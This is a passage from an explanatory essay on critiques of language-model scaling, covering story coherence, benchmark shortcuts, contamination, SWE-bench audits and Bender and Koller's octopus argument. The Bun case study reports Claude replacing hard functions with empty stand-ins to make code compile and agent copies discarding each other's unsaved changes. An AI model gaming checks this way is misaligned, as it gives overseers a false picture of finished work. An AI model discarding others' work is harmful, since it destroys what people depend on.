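Holtzman and colleagues concluded from this work that larger models were unlikely to solve the problem if developers kept training them to predict one word at a time, because such models would still favour bland text. This was a reasonable argument about greedy decoding and beam search, but a weak one against larger models in general, since the same paper offered an easy way round the problem.

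### Faults of the method and faults of the model

Even with nucleus sampling, one of GPT-2's stories about stranded whales began to confuse the whales with birds. *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (2019), by See, Pappu and colleagues, investigated which faults pretraining could cure. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, on stories that Reddit users had written from short prompts. They compared it with the Fusion Model, which had 255 million parameters, was designed to keep stories relevant to their prompts, and was trained only on those stories. Each model wrote 1,000 stories of 150 words at several values of k in top-k sampling, from 1 to the size of the whole vocabulary.

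GPT-2, which had general pretraining, made much better use of the prompt than the Fusion Model, which was designed for the purpose. In one test, See's team took human-written stories and measured the probability each model gave them after the right prompt and after nine wrong ones. GPT-2 gave the story the highest probability after the right prompt in 80% of cases, compared with 40% for the Fusion Model. GPT-2 was also better at distinguishing a story from versions with two neighbouring sentences swapped, with an error rate of 2.2% against 3.4%.

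GPT-2 had seen 45 times as much training text as the Fusion Model, but its stories were nearly as repetitive when both models chose each word from the same number of likely candidates, k. In one story generated at k = 2, the narrator said twice in a row that he had always been a strong man. When See and colleagues let the models choose from the whole vocabulary, both repeated words about as often as people do. They concluded that the decoding method caused the repetition, not the models or a shortage of data.

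The generated text still lacked common sense, world knowledge and coherence from one sentence to the next. At k = 1000, GPT-2 wrote that a plane sat idle "at 3:26 PM on a Thursday night". A sampling rule can only prevent this if the model gives "night" a low probability at that point, so the problem is in the model. See and colleagues thought that real progress would come from better reasoning, knowledge and planning, and that the field should put less effort into fixing repetition.

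The nonsense from pure sampling also comes partly from flaws in the model, since a perfect model would have no unreliable tail to cut off. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) linked it to a known limitation called the softmax bottleneck. A model calculates the probabilities of all its tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers (768 in the smallest GPT-2), so it cannot produce every possible pattern of probabilities, and some tokens that could never come next get a little probability. Finlayson and colleagues proved that discarding every token whose probability is below a suitable threshold can guarantee that only possible tokens remain.

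The storytelling study provides little evidence about scaling in the usual sense. GPT-2 was trained on more data than the model it was compared with but had fewer parameters, and See's team tested only one size of GPT-2. They also used no human judges, and their 150-word stories were very short for a test of coherence.

### GPT-3's news articles

In 2020, Brown and colleagues tested how a model's size affects whether readers can recognize its writing. They had models of eight sizes write articles of about 200 words from the titles and subtitles of 25 news articles. For each model, about 80 Americans read a mixture of real and generated articles and judged whether a person or a machine had written each one. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Readers were right 76% of the time about the smallest model, with 125 million parameters, and 52% of the time about the full GPT-3. They were right 86%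 of the time about a deliberately bad model, so they were paying attention.

Brown's team repeated the test with GPT-3 articles of about 500 words, based on 12 Reuters stories. Readers' accuracy was still 52%, compared with 88% for the bad model. The models in the first test differed mainly in size, so its results are good evidence that scaling alone made short generated articles more convincing.

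The same researchers conceded that GPT-3 still sometimes repeated its ideas over a whole document, contradicted itself, and began to lose coherence "over sufficiently long passages". Their experiment does not contradict this, because 500 words is only about a page and they did not ask readers whether the article made sense. In the article that readers found easiest to identify, the actor Joaquin Phoenix and a television host repeatedly discuss whether he will change his tuxedo without settling the matter. Only 61% of judgements correctly attributed the article to a machine.

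People are not very good at identifying generated text. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on these models, notes that readers do better with longer texts, but that in one study they reached only about 55% accuracy even with special instructions and examples. Being hard to identify is therefore a fairly low standard for a long text.

### Stories of ten thousand words

A more basic problem was that GPT-2 could take into account only 1,024 tokens of text at once, or roughly 750 words. GPT-3's limit was twice that. Once a story outgrew this context window, its opening no longer directly influenced what came next, so a character's age or home town could easily change. By 2025 the leading models had context windows of hundreds of thousands of tokens, enough for a novel.

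In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how consistent such models are over 8,000 to 10,000 words. They gave 2,000 story prompts to a range of mostly 2025 models and had another language model look for contradictions. The reasoning version of GPT-5 did best. Its stories averaged 9,050 words, with 0.09 detected contradictions each, or about one in every 11 stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote stories of similar length with 0.37 each. A late-2024 version of GPT-4o averaged only 1,241 words, despite the request for at least 8,000.

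The real error rates are probably higher. When Li's team planted 1,000 errors in 200 other stories, the automatic checker found 550. Two professional web novelists found 171, but they earned only a dollar a story and finished all 200 within two days, so an attentive reader would probably notice more.

Most of the contradictions concerned facts and the order of events. In one story, a patient is Michael Johnson in the hospital's records and Robert Wilson on his identity card. Contradictions about dates and places typically came about 30% of the story's length after the original statement. In a 9,000-word story, that is about 2,700 words, more than three times the length of GPT-2's context window but a tiny part of a modern one. Longer windows made consistency over that distance possible, but today's models can still contradict a statement that is well inside their context window.

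Errors also accumulated roughly in proportion to length, which suggests that a whole book would contain quite a few. But *ConWriter* (August 2026) found that some models made fewer errors per word in stories four times as long. It warned that a small number of detected errors can produce a low error rate when spread over a long story. It still considered details that change during a story a common problem in strong models, and proposed software that keeps a record of the story, checks new passages against it and fixes any that conflict.

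Such outside help doesn't guarantee a better story. In tests by Li and colleagues, two systems that write in several planned steps made 0.67 and 1.03 errors per 10,000 words, compared with 0.11 for GPT-5. The systems may have used weaker underlying models, so this isn't a fair test of planning. The study also can't show how much of GPT-5's success came from larger pretraining, because post-training had changed too.

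### Work that lasts for days

A long piece of work also requires a model to remember its goal and build on what it has already done. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress on such work with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, is about four minutes. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its tasks could not measure longer horizons reliably. A 50% success rate is far from dependable, but a model that became incoherent after a page could not have completed tasks this long.

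A much larger example came from Bun, a program for running JavaScript code. Jarred Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, described using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The translation took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he is not a neutral source. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found a version of Bun newer than any public release in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which supports Sumner's statement that the new code was already in use.

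The project was split among up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, each with its own context window. Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, which wrote them into a guide for all the copies to follow. A second file recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. One copy wrote the code for each change, and at least two others checked it for mistakes without seeing the reasoning behind it. The Rust compiler then listed about 16,000 errors to fix. Bun's existing tests, with over a million individual checks, showed whether the new program behaved like the old one.

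Sumner also had to step in repeatedly. Early on, the copies disrupted each other's work by running commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the difficult functions with empty stand-ins. He changed the instructions each time. After the merge, his team found and fixed 19 new bugs. One arose because a temporary value, which Claude had marked for replacement in a later phase, was never replaced, and large projects could exceed the resulting limit on file names.

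That forgotten value is like a loose end in a novel, but programmers have much better ways to find one. Bun's old code specified what every part of the new program should do, and the compiler and tests automatically caught many departures from it. A novelist starting from a short prompt has no original to compare with, and even Li and colleagues' automatic checker missed 45% of the errors they had planted.

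## Benchmark scores earned by shortcuts

Other critics questioned whether the models' high scores reflected progress in understanding language. By 2019, BERT and similar fine-tuned models were close to human scores on several standard tests, or benchmarks. Some researchers thought these scores came partly from shortcuts, which are surface patterns that give right answers without the ability a test should measure. A shortcut can be as simple as a word that appears more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

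If that was true, a larger model might only be better at finding such patterns, and rising scores would overstate the benefit of scaling. Researchers could check this, because larger models should then keep improving on ordinary tests but gain little on tests without the usual patterns.

### An argument test with a giveaway word

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a model a claim, a reason for it, and two assumptions, called warrants. The model has to pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do, which would make the choice worthless.

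Ivan Habernal and colleagues, who introduced the test in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), found that a simple language model did little better than guessing. They took this as a sign that knowing which words and phrases occur is not enough to solve the test.

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on the test's 1,210 training items. The best of 20 runs scored 77%, just below the 80% average for people without training. Surprised, they looked for words that appeared in only one of an item's two warrants. The strongest cue was "not", which appeared in only one warrant in 64% of items, and that warrant was correct in 61% of those. Choosing the warrant with "not" in those items and guessing on the rest would give a score of about 57% (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5).

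That is well short of 77%, and on the test items alone the "not" rule was right only 52% of the time. But there were many weaker cues, including "is", "do" and "are". Niven and Kao also trained BERT on the warrants alone, hiding the claim and the reason so that there was no argument to comprehend, and it still reached 71%.

They then balanced the test by adding a copy of each item with the claim reversed. When the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly and the reason stays the same, the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is now right once and wrong once. A model that relies only on the wording of the warrants picks the same one both times, so it scores exactly 50%. BERT averaged 50%, and its best run reached 53%.

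Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This seems right for the models they trained, and the 77% score was clearly not a valid measure of comprehension. But they trained those models on the original items, which still contained the cues, and training reinforces whatever lowers the loss. The experiment can't show what BERT would have learned from a large set of arguments without cues, and it is even weaker evidence about a model a hundred times larger.

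### HANS

The second experiment tested for both the problem and its cause. It used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The usual training set, MNLI, has about 393,000 such pairs. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on it were answering "implies" whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first.

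They built a test called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 pairs for each. Word overlap gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. They fine-tuned the smaller BERT on MNLI, where it scored 84%, and then ran it on HANS:

| Shortcut | Example where it misleads | BERT when the shortcut is right | BERT when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same words appear | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so the doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
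| The same words appear in a row | "The doctor near the actor danced", so the actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| A whole clause reappears | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so the artist slept | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50%. BERT got every pair wrong when the two sentences only swapped who did what, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Paid online workers averaged 76% and three linguists averaged 97%. The workers made mistakes about equally often whichever answer was correct, so they were probably not using the shortcut.

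MNLI was a large part of the problem, because it contained 2,158 pairs that fitted the overlap rule and only 261 that broke it. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs made from the HANS templates to the training data, BERT scored close to 100% on HANS with no drop in its MNLI score. Some of the gain came from learning the templates, since BERT scored 0% on certain kinds of pair when the researchers left those kinds out of the added data. But BERT's accuracy on another team's short comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another, also rose from 28% to 73% in cases where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer.

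So BERT had used a shortcut, and a change in its fine-tuning data largely removed it, with the same network and the same pretraining. That makes HANS strong evidence against taking MNLI scores at face value and weak evidence of a limit on language models. (Bender and Koller cited both this experiment and Niven and Kao's in their argument about meaning.)

McCoy, Junghyun Min and Linzen later fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 models had almost the same MNLI scores, but their accuracy on the swapped pairs in HANS ranged from 0% to 66%. In 2020 Lifu Tu and colleagues found that better pretrained models did better on HANS after ordinary MNLI training, because they learned more from the few training pairs that break the rule. Where such pairs were very scarce, pretraining gave no advantage. This suggests that more pretraining can make a model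 rely less on a shortcut, provided the fine-tuning data contains some counterexamples.

### "A robin is not a"

Both of those experiments involved fine-tuning, so the training examples for the task could be to blame. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, tested pretrained BERT directly. One test compared the probabilities BERT gave to "bird" and "tree" as endings for sentences such as "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a". BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in 100% of the positive sentences and 0% of the negative ones. The results were the same for the 110-million-parameter and 340-million-parameter versions.

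BERT did much better with negative sentences that people might really say. In a small set of these, the larger version gave the true ending a higher probability than the false one every time, and the smaller version did so 87.5% of the time. One sentence was "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very", with "easy" and "difficult" as the possible endings. Ettinger thought BERT did better on these sentences because such statements are more common in its training text.

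A good text predictor wouldn't necessarily pass the robin test, because hardly anyone writes that a robin is not a tree. The sentences come from a 1983 experiment on people, whose brain responses about 400 milliseconds after a word also favoured the false ending. People asked to think about the sentence would get it right, but BERT's only task was prediction. The test shows that negation had very little influence on BERT's predictions in simple sentences, which is a weakness in anything used to store facts. It can't show whether BERT could tell true statements from false ones if asked.

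Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, found that BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". They also trained a new BERT on an invented world in which each thing was, for example, good and not bad. When trained only to predict text, it got about 20% of unseen sentences right, but after fine-tuning to label sentences as true or false, it got all of them right. Kassner and Schütze still thought further innovations in network design seemed necessary for handling facts and logic.

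In 2023 Thinh Truong and colleagues reported that GPT-3 and its instruction-tuned successors were still often insensitive to negation. But in 2025 Tereza Vrabcová and colleagues tested pairs of sentences in four languages and found that larger models could handle negation better, though this depended on the language (*Negation: A Pink Elephant in the Large Language Models' Room?*).

### GPT-3 on a test built to fool models

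Few-shot testing avoided part of the problem, because a model that never trains on a benchmark's examples can't learn their quirks. Brown and colleagues cited Niven and Kao's result as one reason to test GPT-3 this way.

ANLI has the same kind of sentence-pair questions as MNLI but fewer giveaways. People wrote questions meant to make a strong model such as BERT answer wrongly, and the test consists of the ones it got wrong. They did this in three rounds, using stronger models in the later ones. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing gives 33%. In the few-shot setting, GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three rounds, and all the smaller versions were at chance. Increasing the model's size from 125 million to 175 billion parameters therefore barely improved ANLI scores, though many other scores had risen steadily over that range. In 2020 this was about the best evidence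 the sceptics had.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, give recent scores on the same test:

| System | Average ANLI accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, few-shot (2020) | 37% |
| RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, fine-tuned on ANLI | 56% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters | 51% |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion parameters | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 71% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75% |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 78% |

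The two OLMo models had the same training data, so the 10-point difference between them is a fairly direct effect of size. But the smaller one, with only a twenty-fifth of GPT-3's parameters, still does far better than GPT-3 did. It was trained on far more text, which its developers selected more carefully. The scoring also differs, since Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected many of the scores for a model's general preference for one answer, but the gap looks too large for scoring to explain. GPT-3's failure was therefore a poor guide to what its method could do with more and better text.

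### Bowman on underclaiming

Samuel Bowman of New York University, who had helped create MNLI, thought the critics had begun to mislead people too. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), he accepted that hype was harmful and that the studies of shortcuts had been valuable, but he objected to researchers who cited failures of old models as if they were failures of current ones.

A commonly cited example was a 2017 study that added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test. The best system's score fell from 81 to 39 on one version of the altered test. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on that version, yet papers from 2020 still used the original result to describe "current deep learning systems". Bowman also randomly sampled ten papers from the model-analysis track of a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and five examined only BERT. BERT scored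 slightly below chance on a set of pronoun puzzles, while DeBERTa scored 96%. DeBERTa was a later model that researchers could have tested with nearly the same code.

He also argued that an absolute score on a test like ANLI doesn't measure ability. Anyone can build a test on which a given model scores zero by keeping only the questions it gets wrong. Because people disagree about some questions, the same method could produce a test on which a careful person scores zero.

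The ANLI questions had to fool models from BERT's family, so GPT-3's score of 37% doesn't show that it understood almost nothing. But that requirement explains GPT-3's score less well than it would explain BERT's, because the questions didn't have to fool GPT-3. Someone who understood the sentences would still have got most of the questions right.

Bowman worried most about the practical effects. A company that can see its system working will stop listening to researchers who say that the system doesn't understand language, and it may then ignore them when they say that it is biased. He also worried that researchers who underrate current models will not prepare for better ones.

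### Test questions in the training text

A model can also get a question right because the question was in its training text. This is called contamination, and it grew more likely as developers collected more of the web. Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark material before training GPT-3, but a bug in their filter left some overlaps, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

The GPT-3 researchers later checked whether overlap with the training text had affected the scores. For each benchmark, they made a clean version by removing every question that shared a long run of words, usually 13, with the training text, and compared GPT-3's scores on the two versions. Most scores hardly changed. They looked more closely at six groups of tests, including the Winograd schemas, which are puzzles such as working out what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because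 it's too big". The training text contained 132 of the 273 puzzles, though in a different format. GPT-3 did about 2.6% worse on the clean version, and the researchers marked the result with an asterisk.

In several reading tests, the check flagged more than 90% of the questions. In every case OpenAI's researchers inspected, the training text contained the passage but not the questions and answers. They also searched the training text for 2,000 three-digit additions and found 17. GPT-3 got 80% of such sums right, so it can't have been reciting them. Its mistakes, such as failing to carry a one, also suggest that it was calculating.

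This audit was unusually open, and it makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for most of GPT-3's scores. But searching for exact matches misses reworded questions, and the clean questions may be easier or harder than the rest.

### Old tests with words removed

Shortcuts and contamination both raise scores, and from the outside they can look alike. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to separate them by damaging the questions. In one version they deleted every noun, so that "The judge was paid by the actor" would become "The was paid by the". They measured how much of its above-chance score each model kept:

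share kept = (damaged score − chance) ÷ (normal score − chance)

With every noun removed from the questions, a fine-tuned RoBERTa still got about 73% of MNLI right, down from 87.8%, so it kept 72% of its margin over chance. Seven recent language models that answered without reasoning first kept between 36% and 70% of their margin on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference on MNLI, where the two OLMo models kept 68% and 70%.

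MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have recognised the damaged questions. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new questions from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some followed MNLI's instructions to its writers. Others avoided the known cues, such as a "not" in sentences that contradict the first one. With the nouns removed, all eight models, including Grok 4.7, kept more of their score on the MNLI-style questions than on the others. When only the nouns and verbs remained, which removes "not" and "never", the seven models tested this way did better on the questions written to avoid the cues. No model could have memorised these questions, so the cues must account for much of the score the models kept.

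This doesn't show that the models rely on cues when they can read the whole sentence, since anyone who has to guess from "The was paid by the" will use whatever is left. On intact questions that lacked the known cues, all eight models scored between 93% and 98%. These questions were easy, and they were written by two other language models and mostly checked by one volunteer each, but a system that used only the old shortcuts could not have scored that well. The critics of 2019 are still right that an MNLI score can't show whether a model drew the inference or spotted the "not".

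### The SWE-bench audits

Much of the attention has since moved to tests of practical work, where shortcuts are harder to imagine. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the code and a problem description, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The benchmark became a standard measure of progress in programming, and the best score reached 80.9%.

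OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported some errors that raised scores and others that lowered them. OpenAI audited 138 problems that o3, one of its reasoning models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and judged 59.4% of them flawed, mostly because the hidden tests rejected correct fixes. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. The flawed problems make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, so a model that solved every sound problem and no flawed one would score at most about 84%.

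Some models passed flawed problems, apparently because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests depended on an unexplained setting, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem's text and its official fix when given only the problem's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. OpenAI competes on these scores, so it is not a neutral judge, but after a separate review the research organisation Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

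OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the test later in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with a final human judgement found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate panel of software engineers found 34.1% broken.

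These figures imply that the best model passed some broken tasks. If 27.4% of the tasks were broken, only 72.6% were sound, so at least 7.7% of all tasks were both broken and passed. Using the engineers' figure, the minimum is 14.4%. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. But even if the best model passed every broken task and the earlier models passed none, broken tasks would account for about 34 of the 57 points gained, so at least about 23 points must have come from sound tasks.

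## Bender and Koller's argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

The studies of shortcuts showed that particular test scores were weak evidence of understanding, but a larger model might still have done well on a better test. In July 2020 two computational linguists argued that size could make no difference as long as a model learned only from text. According to Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". (NLU stands for natural language understanding, and an a priori argument is one that does not rest on experiments.)

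Emily Bender, of the University of Washington, had been having this argument repeatedly on Twitter. Alexander Koller, of Saarland University, suggested that a peer-reviewed version would end it, but Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025) that it did not. The paper won a prize at their field's main conference, and researchers took sides on its argument.

### Form, meaning and intent

By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a text file, or movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is the relation between form and something outside language. They define it as a set of pairs:

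M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language. I is the set of communicative intents, or what people try to do with language, such as informing someone or asking for help. E × I contains every possible pairing of the two, and M contains only the pairs in which someone can use the expression for that purpose. "Open the window!" belongs in M when paired with the wish to have a window opened, but not when paired with the wish to know when Malala Yousafzai was born. On this account, understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it.

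An expression also has a conventional meaning, which stays the same whenever people use it. Listeners combine this with what they know about the situation. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon for the camera", the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a hand inside the coat, because the words do not describe the pose. Conventional meaning also connects language to something outside it, because people can check whether a sentence is true of the real world or an imaginary one.

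Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings of text. This definition includes GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 but excludes systems fine-tuned on labelled questions, which they accept might learn some aspects of meaning.

### The octopus test

Bender and Koller's main illustration is a story in which two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

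At first A makes small talk. Bender and Koller thought O could manage this, because such messages are mainly social and only need to be coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that when A wrote about ropes and nails. A might be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from the few sticks she has. O has no idea what she is talking about. If she survived, A would discover the deception at this point.

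Bender and Koller added two simpler cases. In one, a model trains on all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, without seeing what any of them does when it runs, and must then give a program's output. In the other, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and must then say how many of the dogs in a photograph are jumping. Bender and Koller called both tests "ridiculous". They wanted readers to notice that the tests are unfair because the training data don't show what the programs do or how the words relate to the photographs.

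Their argument can be set out in steps:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language, such as a speaker's intent.
2. A language model's training data consist only of form.
3. Form alone carries too little information for a learner to work out that relation, however much form there is.
4. A system cannot learn a relation if its training data carry too little information about it.
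5. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

This conflicts directly with the strongest claim for scaling, since adding parameters and text would only give the model more form. Most steps in the argument are definitions or close to common sense, so it depends on the claim that text carries too little information. Bender and Koller supported that claim mainly with examples. These are convincing to readers who already find it obvious that O could not help with a catapult, but they are unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks a hyper-intelligent octopus could learn a lot about rope from a million messages about tying, cutting and climbing it.

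### Children, pictures and baby shoes

Bender and Koller also cited research on how children learn language. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Babies from English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers picked up a new word from someone who was looking at the same object, but not from a voice behind a screen.

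The failure of television to teach babies a language is good evidence that small children need other people to learn one. It is much weaker evidence about a machine that reads billions of words. It also fits the argument imperfectly, because television has pictures as well as words. If television fails to teach babies, they must be missing interaction, which captioned photographs would not give a language model.

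Marcus, the other prominent critic of 2020, disagreed that text was the problem. In a footnote to his essay in The Gradient, he rejected the complaint that it is unfair to expect a system to gain understanding from text without images. "This is absurd; we do it all the time," he wrote. His example was the six-word story "For sale: baby shoes, never worn", which conveys a sad scene without pictures.

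The example shows that people who know a language can learn about new situations from text. But everyone who understands the story has already seen babies and shoes, so the example doesn't really answer Bender and Koller. It doesn't show whether text could teach someone their first language.

Bender and Koller quoted Marcus with approval, as an expert who had been careful about what he told the press, but he and they blamed different things for the same failures. Marcus thought the network lacked built-in machinery for keeping track of objects and events, so he would have redesigned it. Bender and Koller's thought experiments allowed any type of model, because they thought no design could make up for what the data lacked. When GPT-2 miscounted cookies, the mistake was evidence of a problem, but it was consistent with both explanations.

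### Bears and sums

*To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) is a long reply by Julian Michael, then a PhD student at Bender's university and later the lead author of the 2022 survey of researchers' opinions. He asked Bender to correct a draft and took care to present her argument fairly, although he told Quanta Magazine that between the lines he was "eviscerating" it. He pointed out that the octopus story was an illustration, not a test of whether a real model understands. Bender had made the same point in the conference chat, writing that the story was meant to show what was missing from the octopus's input.

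The paper did make predictions about behaviour. The most general was that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". This seems hard to refute, because whenever a model passes a test, a sceptic can say that the test was not sensitive enough. Michael recalled a 2015 panel on the Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that later appeared in GPT-3's training text. Leora Morgenstern, who had helped propose them as a test of common sense, was asked what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She replied that it would then not be "the test we thought it was". She had a point, since systems did later score over 90% partly because of flaws in the puzzles, but someone who always answers this way cannot learn anything from a model passing a test.

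Bender and Koller considered a possible counterexample from machine translation. Some systems had begun to learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated examples. They wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they suggested that it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding.

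Bender and Koller were more specific in two appendices, which describe their December 2019 tests of a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. In one prompt, a man called Robinson shouted that a bear was chasing him and that he only had sticks, and a survivalist began to give advice. In one of the five continuations, the survivalist told Robinson to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, he told Robinson to put the sticks over his head, and said that his heart would stop and he would feel no fear. When Bender and Koller replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to "just hug it and die".

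The other prompt was "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 continued with seven, six, ten and five, and in the remaining run wrote dialogue without giving a number. Bender and Koller concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

Bender and Koller presented the paper on 7 July 2020. The GPT-3 paper had come out less than six weeks earlier, and it reported these results for GPT-3 with example sums in the prompt:

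| Problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |
| Three single-digit numbers, such as 9 × (7 + 5) | 21.3% |

GPT-3 did worse without the examples but could still do many of the easier sums. It was a pure language model by Bender and Koller's definition, so their prediction about arithmetic was wrong. This is also one of the clearest cases in which size made the difference, since a 13-billion-parameter model from the same series got only about half of the two-digit sums right and less than 10% of every other kind. As noted in the earlier discussion of contamination, few of the three-digit sums appeared in the training text.

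Bender and Koller could not have known this when they wrote the paper, and extrapolating from GPT-2 was an ordinary mistake. But arithmetic was a poor example even under their own theory. Nobody can point to the number eight the way they can point to a coconut, and much of what there is to know about eight is how it relates to other numbers. Written sums contain those relations, so text may teach a great deal about numbers even if it teaches little about coconuts.

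The bear prompt is harder to interpret. Michael reports that the writer Gwern Branwen ran Bender and Koller's prompts through GPT-3, which got the sums right and, "with some cajoling", gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Michael did not think this settled much. Branwen had reworded the prompt until GPT-3 produced the kind of text he wanted, which A could hardly do while a bear was chasing her. GPT-3's training data probably also included plenty of official advice about bears, while the story was supposed to be about coping with something new.

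Chatbots now answer such questions sensibly without coaxing. But the prompt is now famous, and developers have also trained the chatbots to be helpful, so a good answer today is even weaker evidence about what text alone can teach.

Michael also noted a mismatch between O and GPT-2. O is tested on imitating B, which is all it has learned to do, while GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, where Robinson and his bear are more likely to belong to a silly story than to a safety leaflet. Michael suggested that GPT-3's news articles were a fairer comparison with O, since readers could barely tell them from real ones. Bender replied, correctly, that people can do far more than write journalism. A page of news is also an easier test than an unlimited conversation.

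### How much the text gives away

In the last part of their paper, Bender and Koller answered objections from colleagues and made some important concessions, including one about their Java example. Programmers often write unit tests, which are short checks that a piece of code gives the right result. If a file defines a function that doubles a number, it may also contain a line stating that doubling 4 should give 8. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from such tests, because the tests supply inputs and outputs. But they argued that the learner's developer would have to equip it to recognise and interpret the tests, and that it would then have partial grounding as well as form.

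Michael replied that the developer would not have to do anything. Unit tests contain recognisable words such as "assertEquals", and the model's ordinary task is to predict what comes next. Halfway through the line about doubling 4, that is the answer, so predicting the text well already requires the model to work out what the function does. Other patterns also carry information. For example, programs almost always use whole numbers within a certain range to look up items in a list, which reveals something about the values that the calculations produce.

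Bender and Koller made similar concessions about labelled data and cues. Marking sentence pairs "entailed" or "not entailed" makes a relation of meaning explicit. The abbreviation "tl;dr" (too long; didn't read) comes before a summary on many web pages, and Radford's team had used it to get summaries out of GPT-2. Bender and Koller thought one could describe a system that used such cues either as finding summaries reliably without understanding the text, or as getting a training signal from the cue that went beyond pure form.

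These concessions weaken the argument because ordinary web text is full of such material, including questions with answers, translations, dictionary definitions, descriptions of photographs and worked sums. If this material counts as more than form, GPT-2 and GPT-3 did not learn from form alone, and the argument does not apply to them. If it is still form, then form carries a lot of information about meaning, and Bender and Koller need to say which part of meaning it leaves out.

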